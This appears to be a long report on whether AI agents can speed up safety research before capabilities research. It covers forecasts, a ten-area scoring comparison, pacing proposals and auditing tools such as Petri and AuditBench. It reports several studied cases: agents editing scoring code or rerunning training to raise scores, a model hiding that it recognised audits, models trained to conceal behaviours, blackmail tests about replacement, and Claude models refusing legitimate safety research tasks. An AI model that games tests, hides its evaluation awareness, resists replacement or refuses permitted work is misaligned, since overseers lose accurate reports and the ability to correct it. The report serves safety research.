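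Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, but no date, for "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

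#### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

They first pushed their dates back. The December 2025 revision put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, using data up to July.

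Forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's personal median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. Three months later, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

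The November forecast uses several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) gives July or September 2027. Doing the same with staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, and with Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does, late 2027. Lifland and colleagues also ran the group's full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth since then.

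These methods are not fully independent, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's benchmark scores or its staff's impressions exaggerate the acceleration, several of the dates are too early. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, a speedup of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that their model was wrong. But METR's central estimate could also be too high, since METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

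Other forecasters have reacted more cautiously to the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. A simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027.

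The milestones in these forecasts differ a good deal:

| Source | Milestone | What counts as reaching it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Research intern | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some worth a few days of skilled work | Declared met in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
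| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Probably during 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | AI can take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027 |
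| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| ronbodkin, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | As above | February 2029, or June 2027 if judgement improves faster |

OpenAI's goal for 2028 is easier to meet than the milestone the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027. A company could have an automated researcher in OpenAI's sense and still need most of its staff to supervise it. Cotra warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining.

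Past forecasts give only modest guidance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, and mostly only company leaders were too optimistic. Todd found that what the leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. If OpenAI's schedule slipped in the same proportion, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. That range is very rough, because Todd's rule comes from a short period and from easier milestones.

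### How long useful help would last

The important period for safety research begins when agents become useful and ends when they become too dangerous to rely on. Its length in calendar time matters, and so does the amount of research agents make possible during it.

The earlier example shows how much the pace of automation matters. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people, and a safety team spends six months with half its work automated, then six months each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. In those two and a half years, it does almost eleven effective years of research. If each stage lasts only two months, the team does about 3.6 effective years of research in ten months. Real teams would do less in either case, since they would have to wait for experiments and learn to use each new model.

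More than 40% of the research in this example comes from the final stage, when 90% of the work is automated. If agents become too dangerous to use at that stage, the slow course yields about six effective years of research and the fast one about two. An abrupt course therefore leaves safety researchers with less time and makes them depend more on the most capable and least understood models.

Researchers disagree about when the danger begins. In a podcast interview that Mowshowitz describes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so on their forecast the safe period could end during 2027. Tadepalli's objections suggest it could last considerably longer, and a deliberate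 slowdown by laboratories or governments could also extend it.

A long period might not bring the help that safety research most needs. In ronbodkin's slower scenario, people have until 2029 because AI remains poor at judging whether a measurement captures something real. Agents could build tests and run experiments in those years, but people would still have to decide what the results meant.

Mowshowitz warns that a plan could fail if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything important happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A safety team can ask which results it would need if capable agents arrived next year, and which it could safely leave for better agents if they didn't arrive until 2030.

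## Whether capabilities research speeds up before safety research

If AI speeds up safety research before capabilities research, the early arrival of very capable agents is much less worrying. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast on an effective altruism forum, illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research still needs new ideas and gets no large speedup until 2032. In the other, agents solve important problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030, while capabilities research depends on ever larger training runs and continues at its usual pace until 2032.

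Two years of capabilities research at ten times the usual pace would produce 20 effective years of progress. In the bad case, safety researchers would still be working at today's pace, and would have done only two effective years of work on the systems that resulted. Speeding up safety research tenfold in 2032 would not close that gap, because capabilities research would still be moving just as fast.

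### A forecast for ten research areas

The forecast's author spent about a week estimating the order in which AI would speed up ten areas of research tenfold. The forecast gives no dates, and the author thinks the conclusions would be roughly the same for any speedup between 2x and 30x.

The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to automation, after skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. The data availability scores also drew on the number of papers on Google Scholar, and the creativity scores on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings of ten papers per area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then scored every area. In the final scores, the author's judgement has a weight of five eighths and the chatbots' three eighths.

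An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven factor scores:

| Area | What researchers work on | Side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Prompts, workflows and memory that help a model act as an agent | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | Making models cheaper to train and run | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
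| Post-training | Improving a model after its initial training | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability tests | Whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, for example | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Better methods for the initial training | Capabilities | 5.37 |
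| Scalable oversight | Helping people check work they couldn't check unaided | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | What alignment means and how it could work in principle | Safety | 4.04 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. Pre-training is the exception, because it needs so much computing power that extra AI labour helps it less.

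The next table breaks down the gap of 1.24 by factor. The last column is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of all the weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Engineering rather than creative insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
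| Little risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Company incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Data for training AI on the work | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Labour matters more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

Feedback contributes more than any other factor to the gap between the two averages, which would be less than 0.1 without it. A capabilities researcher can usually see within hours whether a change made training cheaper, while a safety researcher may not know whether a new test measures honesty at all.

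Differences in computing needs favour safety research and almost cancel the effect of feedback, because a shortage of labour holds safety back more than a shortage of chips does. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, for example, agents tried out a safety training method in about half an hour on one graphics processor. Someone with a new pre-training method has to test it in much larger runs, and adding a thousand more agents won't make those runs finish sooner.

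Alignment theory has the lowest score, 4.04, because progress is very hard to judge (1.38 for feedback) and the work depends on new ideas (1.50 for insight). Even that score looks generous, because more than 70% of it comes from a perfect 10 for needing hardly any computing power. The area averages 1.6 on the other six factors.

A weighted average lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another, which research often doesn't allow. Unlimited AI labour is of little use to a theorist who can't tell good arguments from bad ones. If the weakest factor determines when a field speeds up, alignment theory will speed up even later than its score suggests, and so will pre-training, which scores only 2.12 on computing power.

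### How far to trust the scores

The author asks readers to treat the conclusions as tentative because the weights and scores are very uncertain. The order of the averages stays the same under fairly large changes to a single weight. The weight on computing power, for example, would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for safety's average to equal that of capabilities. The scores are harder to defend, since they come from one person and three chatbots. They also don't translate into time, so a gap of 1.24 could mean a few months or several years.

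The forecast leaves out how well agents can divide up the work, which steps still need people, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move to other areas. It also doesn't account for the possibility that some problems get harder as the easy ideas run out. A large enough advance in AI might speed up all ten areas almost at once, which would make the order matter much less.

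A reader, Ben West, suggested also considering whether quantity can make up for quality. A thousand mediocre examples of an AI hiding a back door in software are useful for AI control research, but a thousand mediocre ideas for pre-training aren't useful for capabilities research. The author agreed that this matters but didn't add it to the calculation.

Another commenter objected to the treatment of scheming and task length. They argued that there is a good chance the AI systems doing the research won't be scheming, in which case alignment might keep up with capabilities, and that the forecast should treat the two possibilities separately instead of averaging them. The author agreed that a more sophisticated forecast would do so, and had already halved the weight on scheming because of this uncertainty. Removing the scheming factor altogether reduces the gap only from 1.24 to 0.94, which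 doesn't change the conclusion.

The more interesting objection is that agents may soon excel at tasks that take hours while still failing at tasks that take months, which the commenter thinks would hurt capabilities research more than safety research. To find out whether a new model is better at week-long tasks, researchers have to let it work for a week or find a quicker substitute. This affects post-training, data generation and scaffolding, but not efficiency work, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Pre-training already has a quick substitute in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Safety researchers could never run the most realistic long test, giving an AI enough power to take over and seeing what it does, so they have always relied on substitutes, many of which are quick.

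The author was willing to defer to the commenter on task length but asked why capabilities tasks would take longer. The commenter then decided the point belonged under feedback. If feedback in those three capabilities areas were three points worse, the gap would shrink to about 0.7, so the objection weakens the forecast but doesn't reverse it. Quick substitute tests also help safety less than they seem to, because a fast test that measures the wrong thing gives false confidence sooner.

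The scores don't reflect the 2026 experiments in which agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. Those results would justify a better feedback score for work on failures that already have benchmarks, but little change to the score for alignment theory.

### Whether companies would spend AI labour on safety

Company incentives have a weight of only 0.5 in the forecast, but they alone could determine which kind of research speeds up first. The bootstrapping plan fails if a company builds agents that could do alignment research and then assigns nearly all of them to capabilities research.

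One reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first is that AI companies already employ excellent human researchers, and only a small minority of them work on alignment. A company that plans to put most of its automated researchers on alignment should be able to explain why it doesn't do the same with its human ones. The usual explanation is competition, which will still apply when automated researchers are ready, because the leading company's closest rival will probably be only months behind.

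Companies can answer that today's models are much less dangerous than those future agents will be, and that they will change priorities when the danger is close. Anthropic has recently changed its priorities a little. It moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

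This shows that a company can shift people to safety without waiting for an accident, but it doesn't show what work the agents were assigned. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the hours agents worked interactively at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. That ratio covers the whole company, including sales and contracts. To judge whether Anthropic is following the bootstrapping plan, outsiders would need to know how much of the agents' work goes to safety and how much to capabilities.

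Moving people to safety research may still matter more than you would expect from the number moved. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits what agents can achieve. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A safety team given a thousand agents but nobody to check their work would gain much less than a team that also got more people.

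The best reply to the worry about incentives is that safety's share of research labour may not have to grow. If a company spends 5% of its research labour on alignment and keeps that share as agents multiply its total labour by 20, alignment also gets 20 times as much labour. Alignment then keeps pace with capabilities as long as agents are equally good at both and the difficulty of alignment doesn't grow faster than that of capabilities research.

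But the ten-area forecast suggests that agents will not be equally good at capabilities and alignment research. If an hour of agent labour achieved four times as much in capabilities as in alignment, the company would have to raise alignment's share from 5% to about 17% to preserve the old balance. The factor of four is invented, but the calculation shows that a constant share is a weak commitment, because it protects safety only if AI helps safety researchers as much as everyone else.

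### Whether automation favours what is easiest to score

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) expects agents to help capabilities research much more than safety research. Developers can use a clear score both to train agents for a kind of work and to pick out their best results, and capabilities research has many such scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the strongest model scored about 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024. By early 2026, several models had passed 85%. Safety properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score.

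Safety scores are also easier to distort, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity during audits and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model recognised the test, although its output mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen adds that laboratories would need a reliable AI overseer to supervise this automated work, but building one is itself an unsolved alignment problem.

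Lermen goes too far in claiming that models can't fake high performance. In Epoch AI's test, agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Still, if a company overrates a model's coding ability, its customers will soon notice and it can try again, whereas it may not discover that it has overrated the model's alignment until the model does serious harm.

A strong reply to this argument is that safety research may depend less on computing power than capabilities research does. Cotra assumes that, with the same computing power for experiments, progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so capabilities researchers would have to become 100 times as fast to improve their methods ten times as fast. If progress in safety research grows with the three-quarter power of researchers' speed, safety researchers would have to become only about 22 times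 as fast to get the same tenfold speedup.

Safety research could therefore keep up even if agents were much less useful for it. Nobody has measured the three-quarter figure, though it is plausible for experiments on small models. The conclusion also depends on the extra labour producing sound research, and spare computing power won't help if people can't tell whether it does.

Commercial demand may also improve AI's judgement on tasks that can't be scored quickly. Companies want to sell AI that can do biology or law, which require this kind of judgement, and some of it should carry over to safety research. But biologists can usually settle a disagreement by running another experiment, so the carryover would help least with the parts of alignment that are hardest to test.

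### Changing the order

The forecast's author is most enthusiastic about safety researchers and engineers building their own tools for automated safety research. The author also suggests that they turn more of their questions into problems that can be scored, for example by deliberately training models with hidden faults for others to detect. Even great success at this would not close the gap by itself, because the safety areas' average feedback score would have to be about 7.7, slightly above the capabilities areas' current average. Other suggestions are to publish failed experiments and internal notes, so that agents could learn from them how safety research is done, and to improve the abilities that safety needs most, such as forecasting and philosophical reasoning.

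Other proposals would change who gets AI labour and when. In the author's example of differential access, a company uses each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The author also wants companies to reserve a fixed percentage of their computing power for automated safety research. OpenAI reportedly broke a similar promise to its Superalignment team, which is a discouraging precedent. Outsiders would need some way to check that a company is keeping such a promise.

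#### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, end of November 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

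Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and may lengthen it. No law requires the longer wait. US legislation on AI has largely stalled (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Judging by public announcements, this short wait is the only one of the three measures (early access, reserved computing power and a waiting period) that a leading company has put in force.

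The 14-day rule is also a weak form of differential access. As quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic will not apply a new frontier model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This wording does not stop safety researchers from using the model from the first day.

How much a wait slows capabilities research depends on how much better the new model is than the old one. Suppose the old model makes capabilities researchers three times as fast and the new one would make them four times as fast. During a 14-day wait, they do 42 days' worth of unaided work instead of 56, a loss of 14 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 90. If the new model were only slightly better, they would lose very little even in the longer wait.

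Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the total delay over several generations of models in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A company that decided for itself which models count as a new frontier could avoid much of the delay.

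Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so this is not independent confirmation. They conclude that the current proposals would not gain the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

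Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland would also like a longer wait but welcomes the short one, partly because it lets Anthropic practise. Compared with Amodei, Lifland sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and less in blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds before safety has caught up. If the ten-area forecast is right about computing power, limiting it would slow capabilities research much more than safety research, provided the limits exempted safety experiments.

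These estimates measure only how much a wait delays capabilities. A wait also gives safety researchers time with the better model before capabilities researchers get it, and how much they gain depends on how quickly they can start using it. A team that needs three months to adapt its tools to a new model would gain almost nothing from a 14-day head start.

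## Integration delays and the tooling meant to shorten them

The three months that such a team spends adapting its tools are an integration delay. These delays often begin before anyone notices. If a new model can reproduce a published interpretability experiment without help, somebody still has to find that out, give the model the right code and data, work out how to check its results, and persuade colleagues to rely on them.

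Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research imagined a year in which AI makes safety researchers three times as fast and another in which it makes them ten times as fast. Together, the two years would yield 13 effective years of research, but Greenblatt guessed that integration delays, safety overhead and the difficulty of speeding up safety work could halve that. The estimate combines these losses. If the delays accounted for a third of the total loss, they would remove about two effective years.

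### Why use lags behind capability

Factory electrification is the classic example of such a lag. Companies began selling electricity from central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't pass half until around 1920. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

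Ben Goldhaber and Jesse Hoogland make a similar argument about research in *Building AI Research Fleets* (January 2025). Assembly lines split craft work into repeatable tasks instead of copying craftsmen, and factories needed new kinds of management, training and quality control. Trading firms needed new risk controls before they could profit from algorithms. Goldhaber and Hoogland think research has an "institutional overhang", in which AI's abilities grow faster than organisations learn to work around its weaknesses. They expected researchers to become managers of many specialised agents. That has partly happened at OpenAI, where most researchers now run several agents at once.

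The comparison with factories is weak in several ways. A factory owner had to scrap working machinery, while a coding tool can switch to a new model on the day it comes out. Agents can also help with their own integration by writing documentation and repairing software, which electric motors could not do. Both differences suggest much shorter delays. But a motor bought in 1900 was still useful years later, whereas laboratories now replace their models within months. If a model is the best available for only six months, a two-month delay uses up a third of that time.

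### Where the time goes

Integration delays in safety research have at least five causes, and different tools address them:

| Cause of delay | Example | Tooling that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | An agent repeats an experiment that failed last year because nobody wrote down the result | Documentation for agents, shared forums |
| Unfamiliar software | An agent misuses a small interpretability package | Package guides, ready-made environments |
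| No trusted score | A team can't tell which of 200 proposed methods works | Protected tests, benchmarks, auditing tools |
| Access to models and computing power | An outside group waits for a grant before it can run its agents | Very little, though written proposals let a team start as soon as access comes |
| Habits of work | Researchers go on doing by hand what agents could do | Shared examples, regular practice |

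These delays can overlap, so removing one may not save any time. For example, a team might need two weeks to document its code, six weeks to build tests and ten weeks to obtain computing power. If it does all three at once, the delay is ten weeks, and having perfect documentation from the start wouldn't shorten it.

Tooling helps least with delays in getting computing power and changing an organisation's culture. In 2025, Hobbhahn warned that a safety method that needs large training runs might have to wait for computing power, however much AI labour is available, because its advocates would have to persuade the company to provide it when every team wanted more. Hobbhahn also thinks laboratories may need a culture closer to a military's than a start-up's, and organisations usually take months or years to make such changes. Improvements to hardware and physical security can take just as long.

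Computing power may remain scarce even when labour is abundant. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) draws on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a scenario in which every employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that each think 30 times as fast. A company would then have 900 times as much research labour, but Forethought concluded that limited computing power for experiments would probably hold back progress. The scenario concerned capabilities research, so this conclusion probably overstates the problem for safety experiments on small models.

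Outside groups also need funding. Hobbhahn suggested funding small organisations that each automate one safety idea, with a budget of perhaps $2.5 million. Of this, $400,000 would pay for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, up to $200,000. If the results improved predictably with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise, the organisation would close or try something else. This would give funders evidence before they commit large sums, but only for ideas whose results someone can score.

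To change habits, Goldhaber and Hoogland advise researchers to spend some time each week automating their own work, and organisations to make one person responsible for automation. They also advise tolerating early mistakes, because a team can learn from them where its quality control is weak. The advice is sensible, but they give no measurements of how much time it saves.

### Documentation and package guides

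An agent added to a project has only the information it can read. The people already on the project may remember that a dataset contains duplicates or that a promising result disappeared with a different random seed. METR thought missing information of this kind was one likely reason AI slowed developers down in its 2025 trial.

The simplest remedy is to put more information where agents can find it. A team can combine a package's code into one long file, publish documentation in a format that coding tools can search, or keep all its projects in a single repository. A 2025 project in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, found that some safety packages lacked documentation that the coding tool Cursor could index properly.

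Later evidence suggests that general documentation does little for agents. Many developers now add a context file, often called AGENTS.md, to their repositories to tell agents how the code is organised and what conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. The files consistently raised the cost and the number of steps. Files written by developers slightly improved the success rate and files written by language models slightly lowered it, but neither effect was statistically significant. The agents mostly followed the instructions, which led them to test more and explore more widely, but the files didn't work well as overviews of the code.

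Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller experiment on three Python repositories, also found no detectable effect of context files on correctness, though it could have missed a valuable improvement of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. Supplying context selectively did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite, so it may still save money.

The files in these experiments described code that the agents could read for themselves. Safety teams may gain more by recording what the code doesn't show, such as failed experiments and doubts about a measurement. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the files to specific instructions that agents can't find in the code.

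Package guides are meant to shorten integration delays by starting from mistakes that agents have made. The SPAR researchers found that agents made small errors with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning package, such as giving a function an argument that the installed version didn't accept. With less common interpretability packages, the agents seemed to misunderstand how the software worked. They kept misusing NNsight, a package for examining a model's internal activity, even when they had working examples.

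The SPAR researchers had an agent write a guide in several rounds. The agent read the available documentation and examples, listed what people might want to do with the package, and tried each task. Whenever it had misunderstood something, it added a correction and a working example to the guide. It then tried other ways of doing the same tasks. Finally, a new agent with no memory of the earlier work attempted a task using only the guide, and its mistakes led to further corrections.

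The method takes little human effort because the agent does nearly all the work. It may also help safety research more than capabilities research, which relies more on popular packages that models already know well. But the researchers published only a few examples, made with Claude 3.7, and didn't measure whether the guides helped agents succeed. Current agents probably need such guides less, given how well Claude Opus 4.8 handled the engineering in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues.

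Guides also need upkeep. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of context files and maintaining them as carefully as configuration files. It describes one such file used as a ledger of known failures, and a guide to a library of agent skills that gave three inconsistent counts of its contents. An agent might follow the wrong line in such a guide, whereas a person might notice the contradiction and ask a colleague.

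### Environments and benchmarks

With a ready-made environment, an agent doesn't have to build an experiment from scratch. The SPAR researchers made one for sparse autoencoders that already includes the model, training and scoring code, so an agent only has to change a small part of the code to test a new design. People with some knowledge of the packages might build such an environment in a day, and agents could then use it to test hundreds of variations.

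The environment should also stop agents from changing the test. The SPAR researchers saw agents edit scoring code without being told to, sometimes to fix an error. If the test expects data in one format and the agent's model produces another, a careless fix to the scoring code can remove the error and raise the score. Restricting agents to a list of files they may change prevents this, whether the edit is an accident or an attempt to cheat.

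Chen and colleagues built a stricter version for their experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour and published the code and benchmarks. The operating system prevents the agents from accessing the test data. The evaluator scores only methods that the monitors have approved, and an agent that edits its code after approval has to get it approved again. Another group could reuse this setup for a different problem, but would still have to choose and check its own tests.

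Benchmarks of safety research tasks would show which tools help agents and whether a new model is ready for a job. The SPAR researchers proposed tasks of increasing difficulty, from printing a model layer's dimensions with the TransformerLens package to replicating an entire paper. In mid-2025 they knew of no such benchmark for safety software, although several existed for general machine learning.

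Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built *AuditBench*, a benchmark for the important safety task of finding out what a model is hiding. It consists of 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then to deny it when asked. An investigator agent questions a model, keeps a log and submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right, which is a fairly generous standard.

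Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools and ran each 16 times on every model, for more than 11,000 investigations in total. The investigating agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than half the time with the best tools. These tools used another model to generate many varied prompts, sent them to the model under investigation and returned all the answers to the agent.

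One of the models praised Anthropic researchers' work enthusiastically but treated everyone else normally. An agent that only chatted with the model had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. A better tool had the model write messages that its users might send, and some of these began by saying the user worked at Anthropic. When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with praise, and the agent could see the difference.

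Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a "tool-to-agent gap". Some tools reliably produced evidence of the hidden behaviour, but giving them to the agent didn't improve its results. The agent often used a tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. A safety team therefore can't assume that a working tool will shorten its integration delay, and has to test the tool with the agent that will use it.

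### Written proposals and shared results

Hobbhahn suggests that researchers in fields where automation will have a strong effect should spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals for agents to carry out later. This would suit research with many independent parts, such as comparing 50 ways of training a monitor, better than research in which each experiment depends on the last. He also wants people to decide in advance how they will judge the results, because a team may have to choose among thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand them.

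The evidence for written proposals is mixed. Human ideas didn't help the agents in Chen and colleagues' August experiments, but those agents already had a precise question and a score. In the shadow evaluations, agents without a score gave up on promising ideas too early. A useful proposal for open research might therefore focus on what would count as an answer and how much evidence an agent needs before giving up on an approach.

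Shared forums and result boards help agents avoid repeating one another's work. Chen and colleagues tested this on sycophancy by removing one part of their set-up at a time. Removing the forum reduced the share of the gap that the agents closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the initial literature review reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access had no detectable effect, perhaps because the review had already supplied what the agents needed.

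Each of these results comes from a single run. The complete set-up scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in another, a difference about as large as the forum's apparent benefit, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that either component helps. Its results are consistent with the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, in which agents also worked better when they could easily browse one another's findings.

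Goldhaber and Hoogland want research groups to publish their experiments with different ways of organising agents, because no single group can try them all. They also recommend small meetings among people who trust each other, since many claims about AI productivity are unreliable. A shared record of failures would be especially useful, because people tend to publish the arrangements that worked.

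### Petri, an automated auditing tool

Automated auditing tools are the most widely used safety tooling described here. Petri, which Chen and colleagues used to check their trained models, is a good example of how such a tool can shorten a delay. Before Anthropic released it in October 2025, a researcher who wanted to know whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced might have had to invent a company, write its emails, build the software the model would use, run the tests and read the transcripts.

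With Petri, the researcher describes the scenario in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. An auditor model plans the test and invents the details during the conversation. When the target model tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up a plausible result. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. The judge model then scores the transcripts, and people read the ones it rates most worrying.

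Anthropic says testing an idea with Petri now takes minutes of hands-on effort. It first used the tool on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Because each test takes so little effort, researchers can also vary one detail of a scenario at a time. In one set of tests, models working for fictional organisations came across evidence of wrongdoing while doing routine tasks. They were more likely to report it to outsiders when their instructions gave them more freedom to act. Some tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, which suggests they were partly following a familiar kind of story.

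Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Early outside users included the UK's AI Security Institute and participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic donates Petri alignment audits to independent Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic wants people to see Petri's results as neutral, which is difficult when a company controls the tool that tests its own models.

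The AI Security Institute (AISI) saved work by starting from an existing tool, Petri, but still had to add to it. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. For these tests, AISI added a layer to Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. To check how realistic the simulation was, AISI recreated ordinary tasks from its own staff's use of Claude. The models couldn't reliably tell the recreated tasks from the real records, but they could still recognise the alignment tests when asked.

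AISI found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused certain safety research tasks, for example because of concerns about the research direction or about taking part in their own training. A lab could have good documentation, tests and computing power ready and still be unable to use a model that refuses the work. Checking for refusals before putting a new model into full use would reveal this problem early.

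Bloom, a tool that now works with Petri, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditor that plays a malicious user trying to get an agent to cause serious harm. Existing auditors often refuse to play this role or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, so their results can make a model look safer than it is.

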